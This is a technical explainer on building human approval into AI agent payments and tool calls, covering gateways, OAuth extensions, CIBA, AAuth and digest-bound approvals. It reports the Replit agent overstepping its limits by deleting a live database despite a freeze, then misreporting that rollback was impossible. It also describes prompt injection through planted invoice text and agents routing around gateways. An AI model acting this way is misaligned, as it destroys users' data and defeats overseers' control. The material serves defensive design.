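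An incident at Replit shows what such controls are for. Replit sells a coding agent and hosts the applications people build with it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application there and had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the application's live database. It didn't need to steal a credential because it already had access to the database. After Lemkin described the incident publicly, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases. Lemkin recovered the data through a rollback, which the agent had said would not work.

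The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the database accepted the commands because the agent's credential had permission to run them. If the database had refused destructive commands from that credential until Lemkin approved them on a page outside the chat, it would not have mattered that the agent ignored the instruction. Masad's remedy goes further for everyday work, because an agent with access only to a development copy can't delete live data at all. But someone still has to move finished changes to production, and that step should require approval.

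### Asking through the agent's program

A tool server without its own approval page can ask the user for approval through the agent's program. The Model Context Protocol calls this *elicitation*. According to the protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server answers the tool call with a request for input, and the agent's program asks the user, then sends the call again with the answer attached. The two modes, form and URL, offer very different protection.

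In form mode, the agent's program displays a short message and a simple form with text boxes, number fields, tick boxes and lists. The user can accept, decline or close it. Everything passes through the program, so the specification forbids servers to ask for passwords or payment credentials this way. Under its rules, the program should also show which server is asking and let users review their answers. A compromised runtime can ignore those rules and return "accept" without the user's input.

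Kodathala and colleagues found a different weakness, which doesn't require a compromised runtime. Using the protocol's Python library, they had a test server request confirmation for two payments to different accounts, one of 10 and one of 10,000. The two requests were byte-for-byte identical, and both payments ran after the user accepted. The library forwards whatever message the server's developer wrote, and nothing requires that message to mention the payee or the amount. This is consistent with the same library passing the audit of ten runtimes, where the arguments stayed on the server and nobody could swap them after the user answered. That protects the arguments from changes, but a user who accepts "Proceed with payment?" still hasn't approved a particular payment.

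The server can fix this by building the question from the arguments it will use and storing those arguments with the question. Storing them matters more in the current version of the protocol, because the agent's program sends the whole call twice. If the question showed 1,200 euros and the call that comes back with the "accept" has 12,000, the server has to notice the difference and refuse.

In URL mode, the server supplies a web address, and the agent's program shows the user which site it leads to and asks permission to open it. The rest happens between the user's browser and the server. The payment service can show invoice 83 on its own page, ask the bookkeeper to log in and record the decision itself. The server has to check that whoever is logged in on the page is the user the request was for. The address also must not contain a ready-made login, since the agent's program could then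 open it and act as the bookkeeper.

In the protocol's form mode, "accept" means that the user submitted the form, but in URL mode it means only that the user agreed to open the page. The agent's program receives no direct report of what happened there. A payment service that treated the URL-mode "accept" as approval would pay Northfield before the bookkeeper had read anything. The service has to rely on its own record of the visit to the page.

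Elicitation, even when well built, reaches only the person using the agent, so it doesn't help when the decision belongs to a manager who is somewhere else. McGuinness recommends a stored task for those cases, and adds that an answer obtained through elicitation is not an authorization until the server has tied it to a user and checked it against its policy. A February 2026 change proposal for the Model Context Protocol describes adoption of the original form of elicitation on remote servers as very low or blocked, and attributes this to the difficulty of keeping connections open while the user thinks. That proposal led to the present method of sending the call twice. *Non-Blocking Human-in-the-Loop Agents* (Caldeira, 2026) presents this method as a way for company agents to pause for a person without keeping a connection open.

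### Gateways for services that cannot change

Many services will never get an approval step. For example, the company may not own the payment service, or the service may be fifteen years old and return only "done" or "error". A gateway can add one, provided that the gateway, not the agent, holds the payment credential.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an open-source gateway on a separate machine that decides whether calls may run but has no approval step. Each user signs every message to the agent with a secret key, and the gateway links later tool calls to the last message it could verify. It then checks whether that user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments fall within set limits, and whether too many calls have come in. By default, the gateway returns only its decision, and the runtime carries out the call. In its stronger configuration, the gateway also forwards the call.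 The agent writes a placeholder for the password, and the gateway fills in the real one after allowing the call.

In Kodathala's tests, 15 models faced eight attack scenarios in which someone without the owner's authority tried to trigger a dangerous tool call. Among the fully tested models, refusal rates ranged from 38 to 100 percent. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since the policy denied those tools to the caller. But it means the company's protection no longer depends on which model it uses. The gateway's check added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

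In a trial on simulated banking tasks, which is closer to the case of invoice 83, the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but also a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Identifying the user did not help, because the hidden instruction and the user's request came through the same session. An instruction planted in Northfield's invoice would likewise run with the bookkeeper's authority, and only the limits on payees and amounts could block it. If Northfield is a new supplier, a gateway that can only allow or deny must either block an honest invoice or let any new payee through, so it also needs a way to request approval.

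Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to add this. The agent holds only a session token, which it cannot use at the payment service. When the agent asks to pay invoice 83, the gateway writes the call in a standard form and checks its policy, which can allow the call, deny it or require approval. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only an identifier.

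The bookkeeper opens the approval page on a phone. The gateway builds the page from the stored call and serves it directly, and the phone signs the decision with a passkey. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends the arguments again, the gateway uses them only to compare their digest with the stored one. If the digests differ, it reports a mismatch and makes no payment.

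A compromised agent can do much less here than when approval is a prompt inside its runtime. It can still propose a bad payment and add an explanation, which the page labels as untrusted. But it never sees the signature or the payment credential, and changing the amount after approval achieves nothing. Because the approval is marked as used before the call runs, one approval can't produce two payments. However, if the connection to the bank breaks during the call, the company may not know whether Northfield got the money, and someone has to check before asking for a new approval.

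ASU can also leave the last step to the resource server by issuing a short-lived signed token for that one call. The resource server has to check the token and accept it only once. This suits a service that the company can modify a little.

Not every commercial gateway binds an approval this tightly. TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approval* describes a gateway that holds a call and notifies the approvers. After one of them agrees, calls to that tool succeed for a configurable period. During that period, the approval is as broad as "always approve" in OpenAI's SDK. This may be acceptable for restarting a test server, but for payments the gateway should release only the call it held.

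A gateway also has to interpret the traffic it receives. McGuinness notes that if the connection is encrypted end to end, a web proxy can identify only the host the agent is contacting. If the proxy decrypts the connection, it can also read web addresses and the type of request. Only a gateway that has information about the service's interface can recognise a payment and read its amount. ASU gets this information from a description of each tool and its arguments, which someone has to write and keep up to date. It denies a call containing an argument missing from the description, and always asks for approval if a tool has no description.

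The gateway is a valuable target because it holds the credentials for every service behind it. Kodathala states that a full compromise of the gateway's machine defeats the design. The company now trusts the gateway instead of the agent, which is an improvement because the gateway doesn't read strangers' documents, but the company has to guard it well.

### When traffic goes round the gateway

An agent can bypass any gateway if it has another way to perform the same action. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ with two agent runtimes and left their built-in tools for shell commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the request never reached the gateway. The model didn't need to be hostile for this to happen, because it had two tools for the job and only one was subject to a check.

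Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. First, a scanning program can read a runtime's configuration and report an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. This catches mistakes, but someone can change the configuration after the scan. Second, the company can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and give it no access to the host's files, so that built-in tools have nothing outside to act on. Third, the company can keep every credential on the gateway. A tool that bypasses the gateway can then still reach the payment service, but the service will reject its request because it has no valid credentials.

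The last remedy works only if no other copies of the credential exist. An agent that finds a payment token a developer left in a configuration file can use it to bypass both the gateway and the runtime's prompt. The company should therefore issue a new credential when it installs the gateway and revoke the old ones. If the payment service can restrict a credential to certain network addresses, it should accept the new one only from the gateway.

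It is also a mistake to assume that hiding the payment tool stops an agent from using it. Tool servers can show each agent a shortened list of tools, which reduces clutter and makes wrong calls less likely. But McGuinness notes that an agent can call a tool by name even if the tool isn't on its list, so the server still has to check every call.

### What the service sees and what it misses

An agent can't bypass a check at the resource server, at least if every route to the data passes through that check. The server also has better information about the action. The payment service can look up whether Northfield's bank account changed this morning, whether somebody has already paid invoice 83 and whether the company has frozen the supplier. A general-purpose gateway has to fetch these facts or do without them, and an agent runtime may use a copy of the invoice that it read an hour ago. McGuinness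 argues for deciding at the server because it implements the operation, so nobody has to teach another system what "pay an invoice" means.

The service still lacks the conversation that would explain why the agent is making the payment. The approval profile lets an access request include a business justification, which would help the approver, but a justification written by the agent is only its own account of its reasons. The approver should see it labeled as the agent's account, and the decision point should not use it as evidence.

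Enforcing approval at each service can also mean that one task needs several approvals. McGuinness describes an agent preparing papers for a board meeting, which reads financial figures from one system, writes a document in another and notifies the audit committee through a third. The user thinks of this as one job, but each system checks its own part and may ask for a separate approval in its own format. Paying invoice 83 could likewise require separate approvals for the payment, the entry in the accounts and the email telling Northfield that the money is on its way.

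The records are also scattered, because each service logs its own decision. An investigator has to match entries by time and agent to reconstruct the whole job. A service's decision is also hard for anyone else to verify, because they would have to run the same policy on the same data again. Within a single service, the approval profile reduces the problem by letting one request cover several actions, each with its own outcome. The bookkeeper could review thirty invoices on one page, approve twenty-nine and reject the last. This doesn't help across services, because nothing in OAuth or the Model Context Protocol gives the overall job an identifier that all the services share.

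AAuth, a newer protocol that doesn't build on OAuth, does have such a name. As McGuinness describes it, the agent proposes a "mission", which can't change once it's approved. The agent then sends a reference to the mission, including a digest of its text, with every call to every service. Each service still applies its own policy, but the logs all point to the same mission. This requires the services to support AAuth.

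A company that can't wait for that can get part of the benefit by sending all its agent's calls through one gateway. The bookkeeper then sees questions in a single format, and the approvals for the payment, the accounting entry and the email go into one log. The gateway can determine when approval is needed, while the payment service still runs the checks that depend on its own data, such as whether Northfield has already been paid its 1,200 euros.

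## Approval through the server that issues access tokens

Asking the bookkeeper for approval is extra work for a payment service, but an authorization server already logs people in and asks for their consent when they first connect an agent. A company can also use it to approve individual payments if the agent's everyday token lets it read invoices and look up suppliers but not pay. To pay invoice 83, the agent needs a second token that permits only that payment, and the authorization server issues it only after the bookkeeper agrees.

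This works only if the authorization server withholds the second token until the payment is approved, and the payment service rejects any payment that arrives without a matching token. If the agent's everyday token can also make payments, the agent never has to request approval. If the payment service checks only that the second token is valid, and doesn't compare it with the call, the agent can use an approval for 1,200 euros to pay 12,000.

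### A token for one payment

Most OAuth tokens carry *scopes*, short labels such as "payments" that grant a whole kind of access. A label like that has no room for an amount or a payee. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a field called `authorization_details`, which can describe a permission as narrow as one bank transfer. Their document, also called RFC 9396, is a published IETF standard. Adapted from its payment example, the entry for invoice 83 would look like this:

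```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["(address of the payment service)"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1200.00" },
    "creditorName": "Northfield Ltd",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(Northfield's account on record)" },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 83"
  }
]
```

- `type` identifies the kind of permission, which determines what other fields the entry may contain. It is the only field that every entry must have.
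- `actions` lists what the token's holder may do. The standard's example also allows checking and cancelling the payment, while this entry only allows starting it.
- `locations` gives the service where the token is good, so that nobody can use it at a different one.
- `instructedAmount` holds the currency and the exact sum.
- `creditorName` and `creditorAccount` identify the payee. The bookkeeper will recognise the name, but the account number decides where the money goes.
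- `remittanceInformationUnstructured` is the free text that travels with a bank transfer. A payment service that wants to match the payment to its own invoice records would do better with a separate field, and the standard offers a general one called `identifier`.

The runtime sends this entry with its request for a token. The authorization server must refuse the request if it doesn't recognize the entry's type, or if the entry contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. Otherwise it requests the bookkeeper's consent and attaches the approved details to the token. The payment service can read them from the token, if the token is in a signed format, or query the authorization server for what the token permits, which is called *introspection*.

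A thief who copies this token can only use it to pay Northfield 1,200 euros, so it is much less useful to steal than a general payment token. But the thief, or the agent, might be able to make that payment more than once, because RFC 9396 doesn't make tokens single-use. Its sample token lasts an hour and comes with a *refresh token*, which the client can exchange for new access tokens. For a one-off payment, the authorization server should leave out the refresh token and set a much shorter lifetime, and the payment service should record that the approval has been used.

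In the usual browser procedure, the entry passes through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. The client can prevent this by signing the request or sending it directly to the authorization server. Neither step protects against a compromised runtime, because the runtime writes the entry. The safeguard in that case is to show the bookkeeper the same details that will go into the token.

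Standing grants are harder to check. Suppose the bookkeeper has already approved payments to Northfield of up to 5,000 euros this month, and the agent now asks for 1,200. Lodderstedt and colleagues give no general method for deciding whether an earlier permission covers a new request, because the meaning of the fields differs between services. They advise against simply comparing the two entries in most cases, so someone has to write comparison rules for each type of permission.

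### Asking on the bookkeeper's phone

An agent that works in the background has no browser window in which to show a consent page. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, gets round this by contacting the user on another device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, distinguish the device where someone uses the service from the device where they log in and consent. For invoice 83, the exchange would go as follows:

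1. The runtime sends a request directly to the authorization server and identifies the bookkeeper. Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*, a guide to one such server, allows three ways of doing this, such as an email address, and requires exactly one. The request can also carry the `authorization_details` entry.
2. The server returns an identifier for the request. In a sample reply from Ping Identity, the request expires after 120 seconds, and the runtime should wait three seconds between checks.
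3. The server contacts the bookkeeper. Connect2id, another maker of login software, typically has its server open an app on the user's phone.
4. The bookkeeper logs in on the phone and approves or refuses.
5. The runtime keeps checking for the result. Alternatively, as cidaas' *Initiate CIBA Authentication* describes, it waits for a notification and then asks once.
6. If the bookkeeper approved, the server issues the token, and the runtime presents it to the payment service.

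The bookkeeper answers the authorization server directly, so a compromised agent can't answer for them unless it can log in as the bookkeeper. The sample's 120-second limit would be too short for an approver who is at lunch or away for the weekend, so a company needs to set a limit that suits its approvers.

A user can still approve much more than the message on their phone describes. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* applies CIBA to an agent that trades stocks. In the sample code, the agent's own program writes the message, and the permission it requests is a scope called `example:trade`. A user could read a question about ten shares and release a token that permits any trade. A compromised agent could also write a harmless-looking message to get the explicit approval that Auth0 argues even a compromised agent would need for sensitive actions. The fix is to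 describe the trade or payment in `authorization_details` and have the authorization server build the question from that entry.

CIBA has other limits because it was designed to log people in. Ping Identity's server, for example, rejects any request without `openid`, the scope that asks for a login. The client starts the procedure. If the payment service has just refused to pay invoice 83, CIBA has no field for that refusal, so the authorization server can't check that the bookkeeper is approving the payment the service refused. The client also chooses whom to ask, which is awkward when the decision belongs to a manager the agent knows nothing about.

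In CIBA, the authorization server issues a token, but the bookkeeper does not sign the payment details. An auditor therefore has no signed receipt to check, unlike with the ASU gateway, and has to trust the authorization server's records of who agreed to what.

### Asking for a fresh login

*Step-up authentication* starts when a server refuses a call. The IETF's *OAuth Auth Challenge* (RFC 9470, 2023) defines how a resource server can reject a token because the login behind it was too weak or too long ago. The payment service would return the error `insufficient_user_authentication`, along with the kind of login it requires (`acr_values`) or the maximum login age it accepts (`max_age`). The runtime then sends the bookkeeper to the authorization server to log in again, gets a new token and retries the payment.

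Step-up authentication is useful if the payment service suspects that somebody else is using the bookkeeper's account. It doesn't establish that the bookkeeper wants to pay Northfield, because the challenge describes only the login. The new token can also be as broad as the old one. If the payment service accepts logins up to five minutes old, a misled agent could make ten payments in that time after a single login. A company that also wants approval has to combine step-up with something that names the payment, such as an `authorization_details` entry.

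### What the authorization server doesn't know

Many companies use one general-purpose authorization server for all their software. It has records of users, programs and scopes, but not invoices. It can check that an entry for invoice 83 has the right form, but both 1,200 and 12,000 euros would pass that check. It can't check whether invoice 83 exists, whether the account belongs to Northfield or whether someone has already paid the invoice. If another agent requests permission to read the accounts for "Q3 2026", the server can't determine which months that covers or whether the user may see those accounts yet.

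RFC 9470, an IETF standard, assumes this gap. In its example, a shop requires a stronger login for expensive purchases, and the shop's own system sets the threshold with "a logic that is opaque to the authorization server". This works for step-up authentication because the authorization server only has to log the user in again, but approving a particular payment requires someone to judge that payment.

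A company can deal with this in three ways, each with its own cost.

A supplier can build an authorization server just for its own service. A bank's server, for example, can look up accounts and payees in the bank's systems. This works well for the bank, but an agent may use twenty services from twenty suppliers, and few of those suppliers will build their own server.

Services could agree on a shared vocabulary. If every payment service used the same fields with the same meanings, a general server could support them all with one implementation. This is easier for payments because banks already exchange much the same information about every transfer. Elsewhere, agreement is slow, and some services will never adopt a shared vocabulary. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft, would let clients look up a description of each type of authorization details and would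 standardise the error for insufficient details. This would help an agent fill in the entry correctly, but the authorization server still couldn't check whether invoice 83 was genuine.

The authorization server can send the entry to the payment service, or to a decision point that has the service's data, and issue the token only if the entry is approved. This adds a network call and another system that has to be running. It also puts the decision back with the payment service, which could have evaluated the call itself, as in the previous section. That approval may be out of date by the time the agent uses the token.

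### Tokens that outlast the user's access

Suppose the bookkeeper approves the payment at 10:00, and the authorization server issues a token that is valid for an hour. At 10:15 the bookkeeper leaves the company, and an administrator closes the bookkeeper's account. The agent processes other invoices first and presents the token at 10:40. If the payment service checks only the token's signature, contents and expiry time, it accepts the token and pays Northfield.

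That payment may be harmless because the bookkeeper had the authority to approve it at 10:00. The same delay is worse if the token lets the agent read the company's accounts on behalf of someone who no longer works there.

A shorter token lifetime narrows the gap. Even a two-minute lifetime doesn't give the bookkeeper less time to decide, because the authorization server issues the token only after approval. The agent does have to collect the token promptly. Introspection also helps, because the payment service checks the token with the authorization server at the moment of use, and the authorization server can report that the account is closed. But introspection won't reveal a freeze on Northfield that the company has recorded only in the payment service, so that service still has to check its own records.

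### Standards and drafts

Two proposals address some of these gaps. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) extends OAuth so that the resource server describes the action that needs approval. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate protocol for agents. Both are individual drafts submitted to the IETF, and no working group has adopted them. The IETF describes such drafts as work in progress, and they can change or disappear.

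| Mechanism | What starts the request | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `authorization_details` (RFC 9396) | Describes the action and leaves the asking to another procedure | IETF Proposed Standard, May 2023 |
| CIBA | The client's own request | Final OpenID specification, September 2021 |
| Step-up authentication (RFC 9470) | A call refused because the login was too weak or too old | Published IETF standard, September 2023 |
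| Descriptions of `authorization_details` types | Helps the client write its request | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Transaction Challenge | A refused call, which the resource server describes | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| AAuth | A refused call, or a question from the agent | Individual draft, version 11, September 2026 |

### Transaction Challenge

Rosomakho and colleagues note that a resource server often can't see a confirmation prompt inside an agent's program, and may get no evidence of the answer that it can check. Under their draft, the resource server asks for that evidence itself. For invoice 83, the steps are:

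1. The agent calls the payment service with its everyday token and signals that it can handle a challenge.
2. The payment service refuses and returns a signed challenge. This contains an `authorization_details` entry for the payment, a transaction identifier, the reason for asking and the authorization server to use.
3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the client, which checks the signature and may show the details to the user. The client then sends it to the authorization server.
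4. The authorization server checks the challenge, decides who has to approve, and asks that person. Meanwhile the client checks back for the result.
5. After approval, the server issues a token with the same transaction identifier. The token may permit less than the challenge described, but never more.
6. The agent repeats the call with the new token. The payment service checks that the token matches the challenge and the payment, and then pays.

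The draft treats the agent and the client as separate parts. In a simple setup, the agent runtime does both jobs. A more careful company can put the client in a separate program, so the agent handles only the signed challenge and the finished token.

This design fixes several of the problems above. The approval starts from the refused payment, unlike in CIBA, and names the payment, unlike in step-up. The authorization server picks the approver, so the request can go to a manager. The draft also forbids the server from basing its decision on an unprotected description from the agent.

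The authorization server also needs less information about payments, because the payment service writes the description and can look up invoice 83 and Northfield's account before signing it. The authorization server still has to display the payment sensibly and decide who may approve it, but it no longer has to check whether the details are right.

However, this protection depends on how complete the description is. The draft's example names a payee and an amount but no account. A payment service that copied the example could accept the token for a payment to another account under Northfield's name, unless it checked the account separately. The service can prevent this by putting the account number in the challenge and comparing it with the one in the repeated call.

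Single use also depends on the payment service. The draft recommends single use for high-impact actions and for actions that would have a further effect if repeated, but doesn't always require it. In the draft's examples, the challenge lasts five minutes and the token lasts two. The authorization server sets a separate time limit for the approval, so a company could give its bookkeeper until Monday to respond.

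As with CIBA, the approver doesn't sign anything. The payment service gets a token from the authorization server and has to trust that the server requested approval from the right person.

### AAuth and the person server

Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, divides the authorization server's job between two servers. The person whose agent wants access chooses a *person server*, which handles that person's consent and records the agent's requests. A resource may also have an *access server*, which applies the resource's own policy. Hardt argues that the same server shouldn't represent both the person and the resource's owner because their interests differ.

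In AAuth, each agent signs its requests with its own key. If the payment service requires consent before it pays invoice 83, it gives the agent a signed statement of the access required. The agent takes the statement to the person server, which prompts the bookkeeper for consent if necessary and can then issue a token for the payment service. Someone who copies the token can't use it without the agent's key. The statement in the main draft usually lists scopes, so the bookkeeper might be approving payments in general. A companion draft covers permission for a single call.

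Tokens like this last at most an hour, and AAuth has no refresh tokens. When an access token expires, the agent has to go back to the payment service, which can refuse or ask for less access. The issuing server can also revoke a token early, but a service that can't receive revocations will keep accepting it until it expires.

While the bookkeeper is deciding, the server can send the agent an *approval pending* response with an address to check and a time to wait (30 seconds in Hardt's example). The person server, the access server and the payment service can all use this response. The server contacts the approver directly, for example by push notification or email, and the agent only has to check for success, refusal or a timeout. Alternatively, the agent can send the person to a web page with a code. Hardt points out that direct contact is safer because an attacker can't trick the person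 with a link to some other request.

The agent's request can include a justification, as in the AuthZEN approval profile. Hardt warns that removing malicious code from this text doesn't stop the agent from describing a payment as something else. AAuth therefore requires the person server to show which words the agent wrote, and forbids it from basing a decision on those words alone if the payment service has described the same operation.

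Many actions have no remote service to describe them. For these, AAuth provides a *permission endpoint*, where the agent can request permission from the person server before it writes a file, runs a local tool or sends a message for the user. The request names the action and may include a description and the arguments. The person server returns "granted" or "denied", or makes the agent wait while it asks the person. A company can therefore decide on local actions in one place, even before any of its services support AAuth.

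But a "granted" response doesn't include a token that a local tool would need in order to run, so the agent runtime must still enforce the decision, with the same weakness as any other prompt there. The arguments are also optional, so an approval may cover "SendEmail" without specifying a recipient. Since no resource server is involved, the approver may have only the agent's account of what the action will do.

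An AAuth mission, the description of a whole job that the person approves in advance, can also list tools that the agent may use without asking each time. Hardt states that nothing in the protocol enforces this list. Local tool use happens inside the agent, where no party accountable under the protocol observes it. The list records what the person agreed to, so someone can later notice a departure from it in the mission's log and the agent's own reports, but a compromised agent could leave the departure out of its reports.

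Hardt concludes that people influence an agent's local actions by choosing a trustworthy supplier of agents, and that the token for remote services is AAuth's "only hard control". A payment service that requires such a token can refuse the agent's payment to Northfield, but if the agent pays by running a local program with a stored bank password, AAuth can at most record that the agent wasn't supposed to do so.

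## Binding an approval to the exact content approved

If a payment service records only that the bookkeeper said "yes", the agent can use that approval for a different payment. *Binding* prevents this by making an approval valid only for the exact action the approver agreed to. It works in much the same way at a gateway, a resource server or an authorization server.

### The steps in order

Suppose the payment service does the checking for invoice 83.

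1. The service writes a complete description of the payment, including the amount, Northfield's account, the invoice number, the agent making the request and the user it acts for.
2. It puts the description into *canonical form*, one fixed way of writing an action as bytes.
3. It hashes those bytes to get a digest.
4. It shows the bookkeeper the payment and sends the bookkeeper's phone the digest, an identifier for this approval, a *nonce* (a random value that never repeats) and an expiry time. If the bookkeeper agrees, a key on the phone signs all four together.
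5. When the agent asks for the payment to go ahead, the service describes the payment it is about to make and computes a second digest.
6. It checks the signature and the expiry time, compares the two digests and makes sure that nobody has used the approval before.
7. It marks the approval as used.
8. It pays Northfield.

The description might look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "pay",
  "amount": "1200.00",
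  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee": "Northfield Ltd",
  "account": "(Northfield's account on record)",
  "invoice": "83",
  "agent": "billing-agent",
  "user": "bookkeeper"
}
```

Its canonical form is a single line with the names in alphabetical order, starting with `{"account":` and ending with `"user":"bookkeeper"}`. The service makes the payment only if four conditions hold:

```
run A′ only if   Verify(pk, (id, n, h, t), σ) = true
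           and   H(canon(A′)) = h
           and   now < t
           and   id ∉ Used
```

Here A′ is the payment about to run, and h is the digest the bookkeeper approved. H is the hash function, and canon puts an action into canonical form. pk is the phone's public key, σ is its signature, and id, n and t are the identifier, nonce and expiry time.

The signature check stops the agent from inventing an approval, and the digest comparison stops it from using a genuine approval for another payment. The expiry time limits how long an unused approval can be misused, and the list of used approvals stops the agent from paying Northfield twice. Many designs also use the nonce as the identifier. Lecture slides from UT Austin show this design, with code that checks the expiry, the digest and the single use of the nonce in only three lines.

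### When 1,200 becomes 12,000

Suppose the bookkeeper approves 1,200 euros, and the amount in the agent's call then becomes 12,000. The cause could be a planted instruction, a bug or an edit to the saved run. The phone's signature is still genuine and the approval hasn't expired. But the service computes its second digest from a description that contains `12000.00`, gets a different value from the one the phone signed, and refuses to pay. If someone puts the new digest into the approval record, the signature check fails.

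The service refuses even if the change is honest. If Northfield left a zero off the invoice and has now corrected it, the bookkeeper has to approve the new amount.

*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, includes almost the same case as a test for software developers. The approval covers one amount, the payment about to run has another, and correct software must refuse the payment. The draft also requires the checking service to compute the second digest from its own view of the payment. If the service copies the amount from the approval instead, it only compares the approval with itself, so the digests match and 12,000 euros can still go out.

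### The same idea in code review

Programmers have used a form of binding for years. On GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, a developer might add more code to a pull request (a proposed set of changes) after a reviewer has approved it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that the developer can then merge the unreviewed code, unless the project has turned on a setting that dismisses old approvals when new commits arrive. To support this, GitHub stores the state of the changes at the moment of approval, which its *About protected branches* describes as the set of changes the reviewer approved.

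GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes three of the gaps that remained even with this setting. First, users could build the final merge on their own computers and include unreviewed changes, because GitHub accepted the merge as long as it named the right parent commits. GitHub now rejects such a merge if its contents differ from those of the merge its own system would create. Second, approvals could add up across separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so a change could go in without any one pull request having enough approvals. An approval now counts only for the pull request it was given on. Third, an approval now lapses if the *merge base* changes, which is the common ancestor GitHub uses to work out what is new.

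For invoice 83, the equivalent fixes are a comparison just before the payment and an identifier that ties the approval to one request.

### One way to write each action

JSON, the text format that most tool calls use, lets a program write the same data in many ways. One program puts the payee before the amount, and another adds spaces or writes 1200 as 1.2e3. A hash function produces a different digest for each version, even though the payment is the same.

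*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a canonical form that removes these differences. It strips the spaces between elements and sorts the names at every level, but leaves lists in their original order. It writes each number and special character in only one way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. It also forbids duplicate names. Otherwise, two programs that read a call with two amounts might each use a different one. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, but several approval designs rely on it.

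RFC 8785 treats every number as a double-precision floating-point value, which holds about 16 significant digits. A 20-digit payment reference could lose its last digits, so two different references could have the same canonical form. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings. But the format doesn't change the contents of strings, so "1200" and "1200.00" produce different digests, and the payment service needs its own rule, such as always using two decimals. The format doesn't standardise accented letters either. Software can store "é" in two ways, so two copies of a supplier's name may look identical but produce different digests.

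Kodathala and colleagues found that the implementation of ADR 0030, Microsoft's design for binding approvals, writes floating-point numbers the way Python does. For example, it writes 1200.0 where RFC 8785 writes 1200. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a verifier written in another language. The Microsoft project documents this limitation. Its effect is that a valid payment is refused, so Northfield is paid late, but the money doesn't go to anyone else.

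It is much worse if two different actions have the same canonical form, because an approval for either would then be valid for both. Thallapelly's draft gives the example of a format that writes each parameter as `name=value` and joins parameters with `&`. An action with one parameter, `a`, set to `b&c=d`, becomes `a=b&c=d`. So does an action with two parameters, `a` set to `b` and `c` set to `d`. The draft fixes this by putting a backslash before any separator inside a name or value.

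When two different actions have the same encoding, a stronger hash function would not help, because it would receive the same input for both. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) make this point about ambiguous encodings in general. They also warn that if the user's device and the checking service encode the same description differently, the user may approve a different action from the one the service reads. Both must therefore follow the same encoding rules. Even careful formats can differ in details. For example, RFC 8785 and Thallapelly's draft sort names by different character codes, so they order some rare characters, such as emoji, differently.

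Two file paths can lead to the same file, and two spellings of an email address can reach the same inbox, so the ASU gateway makes file paths absolute and converts email addresses to lower case before hashing. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) aims to give equivalent actions the same representation whichever agent framework proposes them. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a design for checking approved actions just before they run, instead includes the agent runtime in the action's description, so the same upload from two runtimes can have different digests.

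Treating more versions of an action as equal avoids needless refusals, but each such rule relies on the difference it removes having no effect. The service should therefore carry out the normalised action, not the original text. ASU does this by running its stored description.

### Signing with a passkey

Most phones can already sign a digest, thanks to *WebAuthn*, the web standard behind passkeys. When someone logs in with a passkey, the website sends a random challenge. The phone signs it, together with the website's address, using a key that belongs to that website. Approval designs reuse this mechanism by computing the challenge from the action. In ASU, the formula is:

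```
challenge = H(canon({
  tag:           "ASU-APPROVAL-v2",
  digest:        digest of the stored call,
  approval_id:   identifier of this approval,
  nonce:         random value,
  grant_digest:  digest of a standing grant, or null
}))
```

The tag keeps a signature made for another purpose, such as a login, from passing as an approval. The nonce makes each challenge new. The digest covers the expiry time because that time is part of the stored call's description. ASU writes these fields as a JSON object instead of joining them end to end, which avoids the problem with separators.

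ASU also requires the phone to verify its user before signing, typically by fingerprint or PIN. But WebAuthn doesn't require the phone to display the challenge, so the bookkeeper sees only what the web page shows. The signature proves which payment the phone signed, but a compromised or malicious page could have shown the bookkeeper a different one.

### ADR 0030, SUDP and OASNT

ADR 0030 is an *architecture decision record*, a document explaining a software design choice, that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit team accepted in June 2026. Kodathala and colleagues ran the implementation and called it the strongest outside design they tested. The design's digest covers the whole action, so an extra recipient in a minor field changes the digest just as a new amount does. If anything changes after approval, the check fails with the error `action_digest_mismatch`. An approval works once, and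 the system blocks the action if it can't complete the check. A language model can advise, but its output can't replace a required human decision.

Under ADR 0030, the toolkit keeps a log instead of having the approver sign anything. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. An operator with full control could still rebuild the whole chain, so an auditor has to trust the operator to some extent.

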